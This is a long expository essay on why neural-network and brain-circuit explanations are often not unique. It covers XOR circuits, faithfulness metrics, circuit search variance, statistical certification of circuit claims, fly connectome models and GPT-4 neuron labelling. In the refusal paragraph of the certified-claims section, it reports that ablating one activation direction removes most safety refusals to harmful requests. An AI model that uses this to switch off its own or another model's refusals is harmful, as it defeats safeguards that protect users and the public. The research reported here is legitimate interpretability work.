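In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass these tests. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits by running each possible part of the network on its own with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then tried to interpret each circuit by labelling its neurons as logic gates.

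A neuron can often take more than one label. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If activations above 0.5 count as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If only those above 1.5 count, it is an AND gate. The labels also have to fit those of the neighbouring neurons, which rules out many combinations. Even so, the circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

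Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways, for example as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested two algorithms and found 159 mappings onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

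Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope that models trained on many tasks have fewer explanations for each. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

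The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. Many readers would regard those as variants of one explanation. But some of the explanations also describe different algorithms, and choosing the simplest still left more than one.

One response is that an explanation need not be unique if it makes correct predictions and lets people control the network. Another is to adopt a stricter version of causal abstraction. Interchange intervention accuracy tests only the parts of the network included in the mapping. The stricter version would also require the explanation to account for the remaining parts, or to show that leaving them out makes no causal difference.

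### When the mapping does the computing

Sutter and colleagues (2025), cited by He and colleagues, warn that causal abstraction can be too permissive when the mapping may be any function, however complicated. The test can then become almost meaningless.

Suppose that a network's two hidden units simply copy the inputs a and b, and that the rest of the network computes XOR from them. A researcher claims that the hidden units compute "a OR b" and "a AND b", and that the network then returns 1 if the first is true and the second false. With an unrestricted mapping, the claim passes:

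| Hidden units | Mapping reads OR as | Mapping reads AND as | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To change AND from 0 to 1 on the input (1, 0), the experimenter looks up the matching hidden state in the table and sets both hidden units to 1. The network outputs 0, as the algorithm requires. No input produces the combination of OR at 0 and AND at 1, but activations can take any value, so the mapping can assign this combination to an unused state for which the network outputs 0. The network then passes every test, although the mapping, rather than the hidden units, computes AND and OR.

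Requiring a linear mapping excludes this case, because no weighted sum of a and b plus a constant equals "a AND b" for all four inputs. A linear mapping can still translate between the original adder and the recoded adder, because that needs only subtraction. But a real network might store some variables nonlinearly, and a linear mapping would miss them. Testing the mapping on new inputs exposes one that has memorised examples, but not one that has learned to compute AND. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence only if the mapping is much simpler than the computation it attributes to the network.

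### Scores that depend on the type of ablation

In larger models, researchers cannot list every circuit, so they usually find one and report how faithful it is. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much this score depends on how it is measured. They re-examined a well-known circuit for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had found that the circuit alone recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

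The 87% came from mean ablation of whole components at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit scored the right name above the wrong one by a wider margin than the full model did. Other reasonable choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name higher. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower with ablation at every position than at particular ones.

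Even the order of the arithmetic changed the result. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%, because the circuit's errors are in opposite directions and cancel out. Computing a score for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. For the real circuit, the scores on single prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

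Miller and colleagues doubt that a circuit has one true score, because the type of ablation partly decides what the circuit has to do. They tested this on a tiny transformer whose weights came from a written program. The program reports what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x, and one connection carries only the position of each character. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so the circuit needs this connection. Under resample ablation it doesn't, because positions are the same in every text of a given length and the connection's contribution stays unchanged. Three automated search methods had seemed to miss the correct circuit in such models, but all three found it perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit with the same type of ablation that the methods used.

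Scores also depend on how strictly the test confines information to the circuit. If a circuit includes one outgoing connection from a component, a lenient test keeps all of that component's outgoing connections, while a strict test keeps only those in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on small sets of shared connections in five language models. The lenient test gave accuracies 22 to 85 percentage points higher, and the gap was largest in the largest model.

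### Circuits that change with the sample

Variation in scores between prompts also affects which circuit researchers find. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on many prompts of the indirect-object task. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. Exact measurement is slow, so most researchers estimate the effects from gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each activation. With one common such estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

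They then repeated the whole circuit search 100 times, each time on a new sample of prompts drawn from the same collection, with repeats allowed. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 connections with that index share about 72. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.80.

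Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. In a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections for a task about comparing years. The circuits shared only three connections, which gives an index of 0.086. Yet each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so the error rate gave no reason to prefer either.

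These results show that the search is unreliable, but they don't always show that several good circuits exist. On the indirect-object task, the circuits found in the same Llama model disagreed with it on at least 69% of prompts, so we can learn little about the mechanism from how these poor circuits differ. The Jaccard index also gives every connection equal weight, so it could miss a stable set of important connections among many unimportant ones. Méloux and colleagues had exact effects for only one model and one task.

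### How many interventions a claim needs

If results vary from prompt to prompt, a claim about a circuit is a statistical claim, and researchers need to know how much evidence would establish it. He and colleagues calculate the minimum. They start with a claim about a mechanism, a set of possible experiments, and α, the highest acceptable probability of asserting the claim when it is false. They then look for the false alternative that is hardest to distinguish from the truth:

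D* = max over w of min over alternatives of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ‖P′ₐ)

Here wₐ is the fraction of trials spent on experiment a, Pₐ is the distribution of results under the true mechanism, and P′ₐ is the distribution under an alternative that makes the claim false. The minimum picks out the closest alternative, and the maximum chooses the best mixture of experiments. D* is therefore the average amount of evidence, in nats, that each trial provides against the closest alternative. A procedure that is sure to confirm the claim when it is true needs, on average, at least

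ln(1/α) ÷ D*

trials. With α = 0.05, the evidence has to reach ln 20, or about 3 nats. If D* is 0.01, each trial contributes a hundredth of a nat, so the minimum is about 300 trials. If D* is 0, as with the recurrent network and feed-forward chain that give identical outputs, no number of trials is enough.

A claim about a circuit shows where a value like 0.01 might come from. Suppose that swapping the activations of three components changes the answer as predicted in 94% of trials, and the claim is that some set of at most three components succeeds more than 90% of the time. The closest way for the claim to be false is for the true rate to be exactly 90%. D* is then the KL divergence between a 94% chance of success and a 90% chance:

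0.94 × ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

| True success rate | D* for a threshold of 90% | Minimum trials at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.0102 | about 290 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | about 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.0006 | about 5,200 |

Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. The formula gives only the minimum number. When He and colleagues tested claims about circuits in recurrent networks and GPT-2 models, the procedure typically needed 3.5 to 19 times the minimum. If the minimum is 300, a test could therefore need about 1,000 to 5,700 trials.

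Researchers usually just measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold. He and colleagues simulated this practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The usual method accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. This happens partly because researchers compare many candidate circuits, and the best one may have scored well by luck. The new procedure accepted none of these claims in 3,600 attempts.

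### Small changes that produce large differences

Thresholds also help explain why equally accurate networks, such as He and colleagues' 30 recurrent networks, can appear to have circuits of different sizes. With a 90% threshold, the reported size is two if the best pair of units succeeds in 90.1% of swaps, but at least three if it succeeds in 89.9%. In one language model, the reported size at a 95% threshold changed from two attention heads (units that work in parallel in a layer's attention step) to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy on the task stayed between 97% and 99%. A very small difference in the network can therefore change the circuit's size under the chosen definition.

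Integrated information can jump for a similar reason. To calculate it, researchers consider every way of cutting a system's connections, choose the cut with the smallest loss per connection, and report that cut's total loss. Suppose one cut severs three connections and loses 0.30 bits (0.100 per connection), and another severs nine and loses 0.91 bits (0.101 per connection). The reported value is 0.30 bits. If the second cut's loss falls slightly to 0.89 bits, its loss per connection becomes 0.099, and the reported value jumps to 0.89 bits.

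This is how He and colleagues' surrogate networks could predict interventions almost perfectly and still sometimes get the quantity wrong. The researchers had fitted them to 262,144 observed transitions, so a lack of data was not the main problem. In one example close to a jump, the surrogate's value was at least 2.5 times the true value during part of training.

A true value far above the claimed minimum doesn't make the claim easy to establish either. Near one jump in the value, the true value exceeded the claimed minimum by about 0.39 bits however close the system was to the jump, but the number of trials needed grew with the inverse square of the system's distance from it. This was because the closest alternative that would make the claim false lay just across the jump, where the value was much lower.

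### Certified claims about language models

The theory is also encouraging, because many claims about real models can be tested with a manageable number of trials. He and colleagues tested seven language models, with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion weights, on indirect-object identification, naming a country's capital, and multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of attention heads whose activations carried the answer, and estimated the success rates in a pilot study. They then recorded each claim and the number of trials they expected it to need before running new interventions to test it.

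The procedure confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a set of at most a given number of heads would be enough. Confirming each claim took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. In 89% of cases, the number of interventions fell within the range recorded in advance, which was meant to contain it 80% of the time. Every confirmed set also exceeded its threshold on a separate sample of prompts.

He and colleagues chose claims that the pilot study already supported and that they could test within their budget, so the success rate shows that the procedure works on promising claims, not that 99% of published circuits are right. The claims are also narrow, covering only whether replacing certain heads' outputs at the last token usually changes the answer as predicted. They don't cover what the heads compute, how the relevant information reached them, or whether another set of heads would do as well.

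Showing that no smaller set of heads is enough takes more work, because it means ruling out every smaller set. Checking each head in a model on its own took about 1,000 interventions, and checking every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the upper and lower limits on circuit size were equal, which gave the exact size. Naming capitals required exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but three in both a smaller and a larger model of the same family. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

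He and colleagues applied the same method to refusals. In five models, 120 to 200 trials were enough to confirm that removing a single direction from the activations stops refusals of more than 90% of harmful requests. On 572 such requests, the models' refusal rates fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. An incomplete explanation can therefore predict an important effect of an intervention very well.

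### Different circuits, possibly one mechanism

Different circuits may often be just different samples of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue this from experiments on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, after which the model had to copy the target. The rule was always the same, but the words came either from one of four groups, which differed in how common their words were in the training text, or from a mixture of all four.

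An automated search removed connections one at a time when doing so had little effect on the output. Three searches for each model and type of prompt gave 75 circuits. The search must choose arbitrarily whenever two connections can do the same job. Removing either one has little effect while the other remains, but once one is gone, the other becomes essential. A slight difference in the prompts can determine which one is kept.

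In the largest model, two circuits for words of the same frequency had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for words of different frequencies. Circuits of equal size with these scores would share about 56% and 54% of their connections. Repeating the search therefore changed the circuit almost as much as changing the words did. But the circuits worked well on each other's prompts, with an average accuracy of 86%, compared with 88% on the type of prompt used to find them.

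Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or give an answer memorised during training, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Circuits for the same rule were 99.9% as accurate on each other's prompts as on their own. Circuits for different rules were right only 58% of the time when swapped, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

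The evidence for interchangeable circuits is therefore fairly strong for this copying task, except in the largest model. There, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and included most of the connections in the others. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits also worked well on each other's prompts, but the difference between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models.

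Another experiment swapped a model's internal state between prompts with rare and common words, at the position where it predicts the answer. In all but the smallest model, at least 94% of the time the output changed to the target answer of the prompt that supplied the state. But the swap worked best in the last layer or a few layers before it. By then the model may already have computed the answer, so two different ways of computing it could both pass this test if they stored the answer in the same form.

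The results justify treating two different lists of connections as evidence of two mechanisms only if the circuits also behave differently. Researchers can repeat the search and keep the connections that recur. In all but the smallest model, connections found for at least three of the five types of prompt recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

But we can't identify a network's mechanism just by showing that its circuits behave interchangeably. All 85 XOR circuits in Méloux and colleagues' small network gave the right answer on every input, so they would pass any test that swaps prompts, yet they allowed incompatible interpretations. The argument also applies only to circuits within one network, so it can't explain why naming capitals takes two heads in one model and three in another.

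The Pythia models may contain several working routes. Biologists call such redundancy degeneracy, and different brain circuits can likewise produce similar activity. Alternatively, the models may use one large, overlapping mechanism, with the search cutting out different parts of it. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results fit both possibilities, and that telling them apart would require ablating several of the circuits.

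## Brain simulations compared with recorded brain activity

Neuroscientists also have to choose between many possible mechanisms, and they have much less information. Nobody can measure the strength of every connection in a living brain, so a brain simulation combines measured quantities with others that researchers guess or fit. They can then compare the simulation's activity with recordings from real neurons.

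### What a connectome contains and omits

A connectome is a map that shows which neurons connect and how many synapses, or contact points, each connection has. Researchers usually make one by imaging a brain in very thin layers with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from layer to layer.

The map omits much of what determines a neuron's activity. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used a simple model neuron that makes the gap easy to see. In simplified notation, its voltage V changes according to

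τ × (rate of change of V) = −V + V_rest + total input

and each neuron j that connects to it contributes

sign × s × N × max(0, V_j)

to the total input. The connectome supplies N, the number of synapses. It doesn't supply the neuron's response time τ, its resting voltage V_rest or the strength s of a single synapse. The sign, which is positive if neuron j excites the other neuron and negative if it inhibits it, came from separate data on which genes the cells express.

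Real neurons also communicate in ways that these equations leave out. Some pass current directly to one another through electrical synapses, and some release chemicals that spread beyond the synapse and change how other neurons respond. A connectome doesn't record the neurons' activity, so a simulation needs a starting state from somewhere else. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that realistic models of spiking neurons remain underconstrained even with the best available connectivity data.

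### Similar rhythms from different circuits

*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) measured how much the unknown quantities in a very small circuit can vary while its activity stays similar. In crabs and lobsters, a circuit containing three types of neuron that fire in a fixed order produces a rhythm that moves the stomach muscles. The paper simulated a three-cell version of this circuit with more than 20 million combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths.

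About 4 million combinations, or 20%, produced a rhythm with the cells firing in the right order. About 450,000, or 2.2%, also had timing within the range measured in real animals. The successful circuits' parameters varied widely, even among some with almost indistinguishable rhythms. The percentages depend on which values the researchers chose to try, so they aren't the odds that a random circuit would work. But a recorded rhythm can rule out most combinations and still leave hundreds of thousands.

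A more recent study found the same in a model of the dentate gyrus, a part of the mammalian brain involved in memory. According to *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation*, 47 simulated networks met the researchers' criteria. Four of them had similar activity and separated similar inputs equally well, although their synapse strengths differed greatly. In one of the four, an entire type of neuron never fired.

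Researchers can compare wiring and function more directly in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, because it has only 302 neurons and their connections have been mapped. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others. They measured signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons, and the results differed from predictions based on the wiring. Some neurons responded despite having no direct connection to the activated neuron. Using mutant worms, the researchers traced part of the difference to chemicals released outside synapses, some of which acted in less than a second.

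The measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did. Some advantage is expected, since the measurements are recordings of activity too. The responses between unconnected neurons are stronger evidence, because a complete map of synapses would miss them.

### The same wiring and task with different activity

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked whether knowing a brain's task could make up for the missing physiology. They used an artificial "teacher" network in place of the brain, and trained a "student" network with the same connections but unknown cell properties to do what the teacher did. The student often performed the task well even though its individual neurons behaved differently from the teacher's.

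A small invented network shows how this can happen. Two neurons receive the same input x, each multiplies it by its own gain, and the network outputs the sum. If the teacher's gains are 3 and 1, its output is 4x. A student with gains of 2 and 2 has the same wiring and output, but neither gain matches the teacher's. Recording the teacher's first neuron shows that its gain is 3. The two gains must sum to 4, so a student fitted to both the output and the recording has a second gain of 1 and correctly predicts the neuron that wasn't recorded.

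With ten such neurons, this would take nine recordings. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that in recurrent networks, recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to make the rest of the student's activity match the teacher's. A recorded neuron in a recurrent network receives signals from many others through known connections, so its activity limits what theirs can be. Their theory can also identify the most informative neurons to record. However, it assumes that the student's wiring is right and that the student's equations describe the teacher's neurons. The worm experiments show why the first assumption may fail in an animal.

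### A fly model that predicted recordings it was not fitted to

Lappalainen and colleagues had more success with the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects visual motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. It has only 734 unknown parameters because neurons of the same type share a response time and resting voltage, and connections between two given types share a strength per synapse.

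Lappalainen and colleagues fitted these parameters to a task, without using recordings of neural activity. The model received clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film, and a small decoder network estimated the optic flow, which is the direction and speed of motion in each part of the image. The decoder received the neurons' activity at only a single moment, so the fly model had to detect the motion. The researchers trained 50 models with the same wiring and compared the ten that performed best with recordings from 26 earlier studies.

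Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to darkness. The median response across the models was correct for all 32, and the best single model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges, and that the cells providing their main input do not respond selectively to direction. But the models made some errors, such as Tm4 cells in the best-performing group responding to flashes of light with the wrong sign.

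Some of these successes did not depend on training. Models with the real wiring but random parameters also predicted well whether cells prefer light or darkness, but they predicted direction preferences poorly. Models trained with only the connections between cell types, without the detailed wiring of individual cells, predicted activity poorly. So the wiring and the signs of the connections accounted for much of the success in predicting light and dark preferences, while direction selectivity required both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

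The task did not fully determine how the models' cells responded. T4c cells in the fly respond to upward motion, but the 50 models formed three groups, in which these cells preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group did only about 0.4% better than the group with the opposite preference. These two groups also differed in whether two of the cell types that inhibit T4 cells responded to light or darkness. The models with the correct T4c preference got both of those types right. This is a real example of the effect that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar describe, in which measuring one neuron narrows the possibilities for others.

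Individual models are less reliable than the results for the best ten might suggest. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) examined the preferred directions of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes in all 50 models. Of the 400 preferences, 190 were within 45 degrees of the direction found in flies, compared with about 100 expected by chance. In the ten models with the lowest recorded task error, 51 of the 80 preferences were within 45 degrees.

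The fly model's success is compatible with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result because fitting the fly model was an easier problem. Sharing parameters within cell types left few unknowns, and the synapse counts gave the relative strengths of many connections. The wiring was also sparse, with most pairs of neurons unconnected. Lappalainen and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity on artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. When they reconstructed a network using its connections but not their strengths, the median correlation between its neurons' responses and the original's was 0.85 if 10% of possible connections existed, but only 0.38 if 80% did. When they also used noisy estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Many of the comparisons with real flies were also coarse. A model can correctly predict whether a cell prefers light or darkness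 while getting its activity from moment to moment wrong.

### Testing whether the real wiring matters

When a model with real wiring performs well, the wiring may not be the reason, because a model with different wiring might do as well. Researchers therefore compare the real-wiring model with null models, in which they shuffle some connections while preserving other properties, such as how many connections each neuron has.

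A comparison between real and shuffled wiring can be unfair if researchers adjust the unknown physiology until the real wiring works and then use the same values for the shuffled wiring. Suppose two wirings are equally good, each learning a task in half of all physiological settings, independently of the other. If researchers keep only the settings in which the first wiring learns, it succeeds every time and the second succeeds half the time.

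Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, measured this bias by labelling one of each pair of shuffled wirings "real" and comparing the two. The labelled wiring had an average advantage of about 0.016 in a model of the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fly's brain. In a model of the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing, the advantage was as large as 0.18.

Liu then compared real and shuffled wiring in three ways. The first comparison used physiological values chosen because the real wiring worked with them, the second used values chosen separately for each wiring, and the third also chose values separately but allowed only those consistent with experiments. In the mushroom-body model, 5,177 Kenyon cells responded to odours and sent signals to 96 output neurons, while dopamine neurons signalled reward or punishment. The model learned 60 odours in turn, and its score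 was the share it still classified correctly at the end. Liu tried 200 combinations of seven unmeasured quantities in this model. For the direction-tracking model, which had 155 neurons, Liu tried 400 combinations of six quantities, and the score measured how well the model remembered a direction in darkness.

| Advantage of the real wiring over | Chosen for the real wiring | Chosen for each wiring | Chosen for each, within measured limits |
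|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reward and punishment signals | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Shuffled Kenyon-cell outputs | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Rewired direction circuit | +0.72 | about +0.61 | no suitable data |

Separate reward and punishment signals helped under all three methods. The direction circuit also clearly depended on its wiring, since it maintained a stable memory in 42% of the settings and the fully rewired versions did so in none. Choosing physiology separately for each wiring had seemed to confirm that the real Kenyon-cell outputs were an advantage, but they became a disadvantage when Liu kept to the experimental limits.

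Which wiring did better depended on an unmeasured quantity, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. This subtype makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. The real wiring did better when α′β′ cells were less than about 15% of the active cells, and the shuffled wiring did better when they were more than about 22%. Experiments suggest that α′β′ cells are the most excitable subtype, so their share of active cells should be above 17.7%. But the model seldom learned in that range, so the settings in which it learned were mostly unrealistic.

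Imaging data put the actual share at about 44%. Near this value, the model with real wiring learned in only 1 of 120 settings, while the version with shuffled outputs learned in 34%. Flies do learn odours, so Liu concludes that the model is missing something, not that the fly's wiring is bad. The evidence for the reversal is also weaker than it looks in the table. The reversal appeared again in a repeat with new settings, but only 11 of those settings were both above 17.7% and allowed the model to learn.

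Liu tested the fly visual model with a mirrored connectome, which reverses the spatial offset of every connection. With the same physiology, the mirrored version computes for a video rotated by 180 degrees what the original computes for the unrotated video, so it can do almost as well. Its best error was at most about 0.07 above the original's in the typical model. But when Liu made the usual comparison, keeping the original's physiology and decoder, the mirrored version had a median error of 7.01, compared with 5.25 for the original and 5.74 for wiring whose spatial pattern was destroyed by shuffling. Always answering that nothing is moving gives an error of 5.77. The usual comparison therefore ranked the almost equivalent mirrored wiring below the shuffled wiring in all 50 models.

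Retraining for 20,000 steps reduced the mirrored version's error, but it still performed worse than the shuffled version in all five models tested. Liu couldn't fully reproduce the original training from scratch, so it is unknown whether shuffled visual wiring would perform as well as the real wiring if each were fully trained separately.

Other tests suggest that the answer depends on which property researchers measure. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that the overall response of a larval fly's brain depends on the number and strength of its connections, while how inputs travel through it depends on the exact wiring. Liu also describes a study of human connectomes by Bertamini and colleagues that found the placement of strong and weak connections accounted for 28% to 75% of the adult brain's apparent advantage, depending on the null model.

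### One connectome and 50 different mechanisms

Dhawan kept the wiring of the fly visual model fixed and asked whether the 50 trained versions supported the same claims about mechanism. For comparison, Dhawan trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image-processing network, on the same task without any fly wiring.

Both the fly models and the convolutional networks reproduced an illusion called reverse-phi, in which a moving pattern seems to reverse direction if light and dark swap at every step. With one pattern moving at 98.6 degrees per second, 46 of the 50 fly models showed the illusion, but only 25 did at 65.7 degrees per second. With a wider pattern at the slower speed, all ten small and medium convolutional networks showed it. Reproducing the illusion is therefore not evidence that a model works as it does because of the fly's wiring.

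Real flies also turn in response to certain stationary patterns of light and shade. Dhawan predicted before the test that at least 35 of the 50 fly models would indicate motion in the direction that flies turn. Only three did so for one pattern, and three others for its opposite. Training on optic flow might explain this, because it penalises a model for indicating motion in stationary things, but the experiment didn't establish the cause.

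The models also responded differently to damage. Dhawan silenced the outputs of all T4 and T5 cells and tested whether the direction of motion in eight clips could still be decoded from each model. In 40 models it could be decoded for at most two clips, but in two models it could still be decoded for six. Silencing the cells also removes eight of the decoder's 34 inputs, so part of the effect may not come from the fly circuit itself. In a second experiment, Dhawan began with a basic set of cell types and added others until T4 and T5 regained most of their tuning. This took no more than 15 additions in 25 of the 50 models, and failed within that limit in the rest. Dhawan checked six of the 25 to see whether the responses were also about the right size, and they were in only two.

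This variation may not be limited to one model of vision, but a small circuit can be almost unique if the performance standard is strict. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, examined a published circuit of 148 neurons that is sufficient for walking in a fly simulator. The circuit worked in all 32 tests with new parameter values, but none of the versions they made by removing one or two neurons did. When they allowed performance to fall by 0.10 instead of 0.05, alternative circuits of 148 or 149 neurons also passed. The number of explanations therefore depends partly on how much error researchers accept. Mahdavi and colleagues stress that their results describe the simulator and don't show which neurons a living fly needs.

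### Standard analyses of a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording could check standard analyses against the known design of their microprocessor, which nobody can do with a brain because its true design is unknown. Besides disabling transistors, they applied several methods that neuroscientists use on recordings, treating each transistor switching on as a neuron firing.

One method is to look for tuning, a relation between a cell's activity and some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. Some transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, although they are only very indirectly connected to it. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that resembled those recorded from brains but revealed little about how the chip works. A method that summarises many recordings with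 a few shared patterns did better, as some of its patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that controls memory reads and writes. But someone would already need to know the chip's design to recognise what those patterns meant.

One reasonable objection to the comparison is that Jonas and Kording used three complete games as their behaviours, whereas a neuroscientist would vary the stimulus to test particular hypotheses. Another is that engineers designed the chip to perform exact steps in order, and one broken transistor can stop everything. Brains often spread a function over many neurons, which may suit methods that average over groups. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* argues that trained networks are a better testing ground, because they are more like brains and researchers can still observe and change every part.

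These objections make it hard to estimate how often the same methods mislead people who study brains. The warning about tuning and rhythms still applies, because the chip produced both in familiar forms and neither led to the correct explanation of how it works.

### What carries over to artificial networks

Someone who has an artificial network's weights mostly avoids the problem of unknown physiology, and no chemical signals travel outside the listed connections. A copy of the network therefore doesn't need recordings to choose between settings, whereas Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student networks did. The problem returns for outsiders who can see only a model's answers, and for anyone who trains a replacement model, because the replacement's parameters are again chosen to fit.

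The bias that Liu measured can also affect comparisons between replacement models. If researchers tune one method until it works and use the same settings for its rival, they may mistake better tuning for a better account of the mechanism. Tuning each method separately is fairer, but the mushroom-body result shows that this can still mislead if the best settings are unrealistic. For a language model, the equivalent check would be to allow only settings consistent with what is known about its activations.

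Like the 50 fly models, artificial networks trained on the same task can learn different mechanisms. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* describes this in networks that differed only in their starting values. Researchers therefore need to examine several trained networks before attributing a mechanism to the architecture or the task.

Researchers can test their analysis tools on a simulation because they have access to every connection. Dhawan replaced the signal through each of the fly model's 604 groups of connections in turn with its average over other stimuli (mean ablation), then compared the measured effects with a quick gradient-based estimate. The estimated and measured rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 when the estimate also assumed mean ablation, but only 0.13 when it assumed the signals were set to zero (zero ablation). Even the better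 estimate included only about 13 of the 20 most important groups in its top 20. Researchers can't yet run this check on a real fly, but they can run it on a sample of connections in any language model whose weights they have.

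## Using a copy of a model to describe its internal states

A recorded activation is a list of numbers, and someone has to work out what they represent. Ameisen and colleagues did much of this labelling by hand and found that several of their labels were wrong. A language model can label activations much faster, and some recent methods use a copy of the model under study. But a language model's labels can be fluent and still be false, so researchers need a way to score them.

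### Describing a neuron and predicting its activity

In 2023, OpenAI used its model GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. The procedure in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text together with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
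2. GPT-4 reads text without the activations and uses the description to predict them.
3. Software compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is essentially the correlation between them, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones.

More than 1,000 descriptions, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions, though people still wrote better ones. GPT-4 also makes the predictions used for scoring, so a low score may mean that it predicted badly from a good description.

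A high score can mislead too. Suppose a neuron responds to any amount of money, and GPT-4 describes it as responding to numbers after a dollar sign. In 10,000 tokens of American news containing 100 amounts, 98 of them in dollars, this description would score about 0.99. In 10,000 tokens of European news containing 100 amounts, only ten of them in dollars, it would score about 0.31. Unless the data change, the score can't distinguish what the neuron responds to from something that merely occurs alongside it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that the OpenAI researchers recognised this problem.

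A single short description may also be the wrong format. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that forcing one description on a neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns produces vague generalisations. A low score could therefore mean either that the neuron has no single meaning or that it has one nobody has found.

### How many neurons have one meaning

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2023 project and is now at the AI company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers had mostly failed to find the neurons' meanings. According to Hindustan Times, he had interpreted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way.

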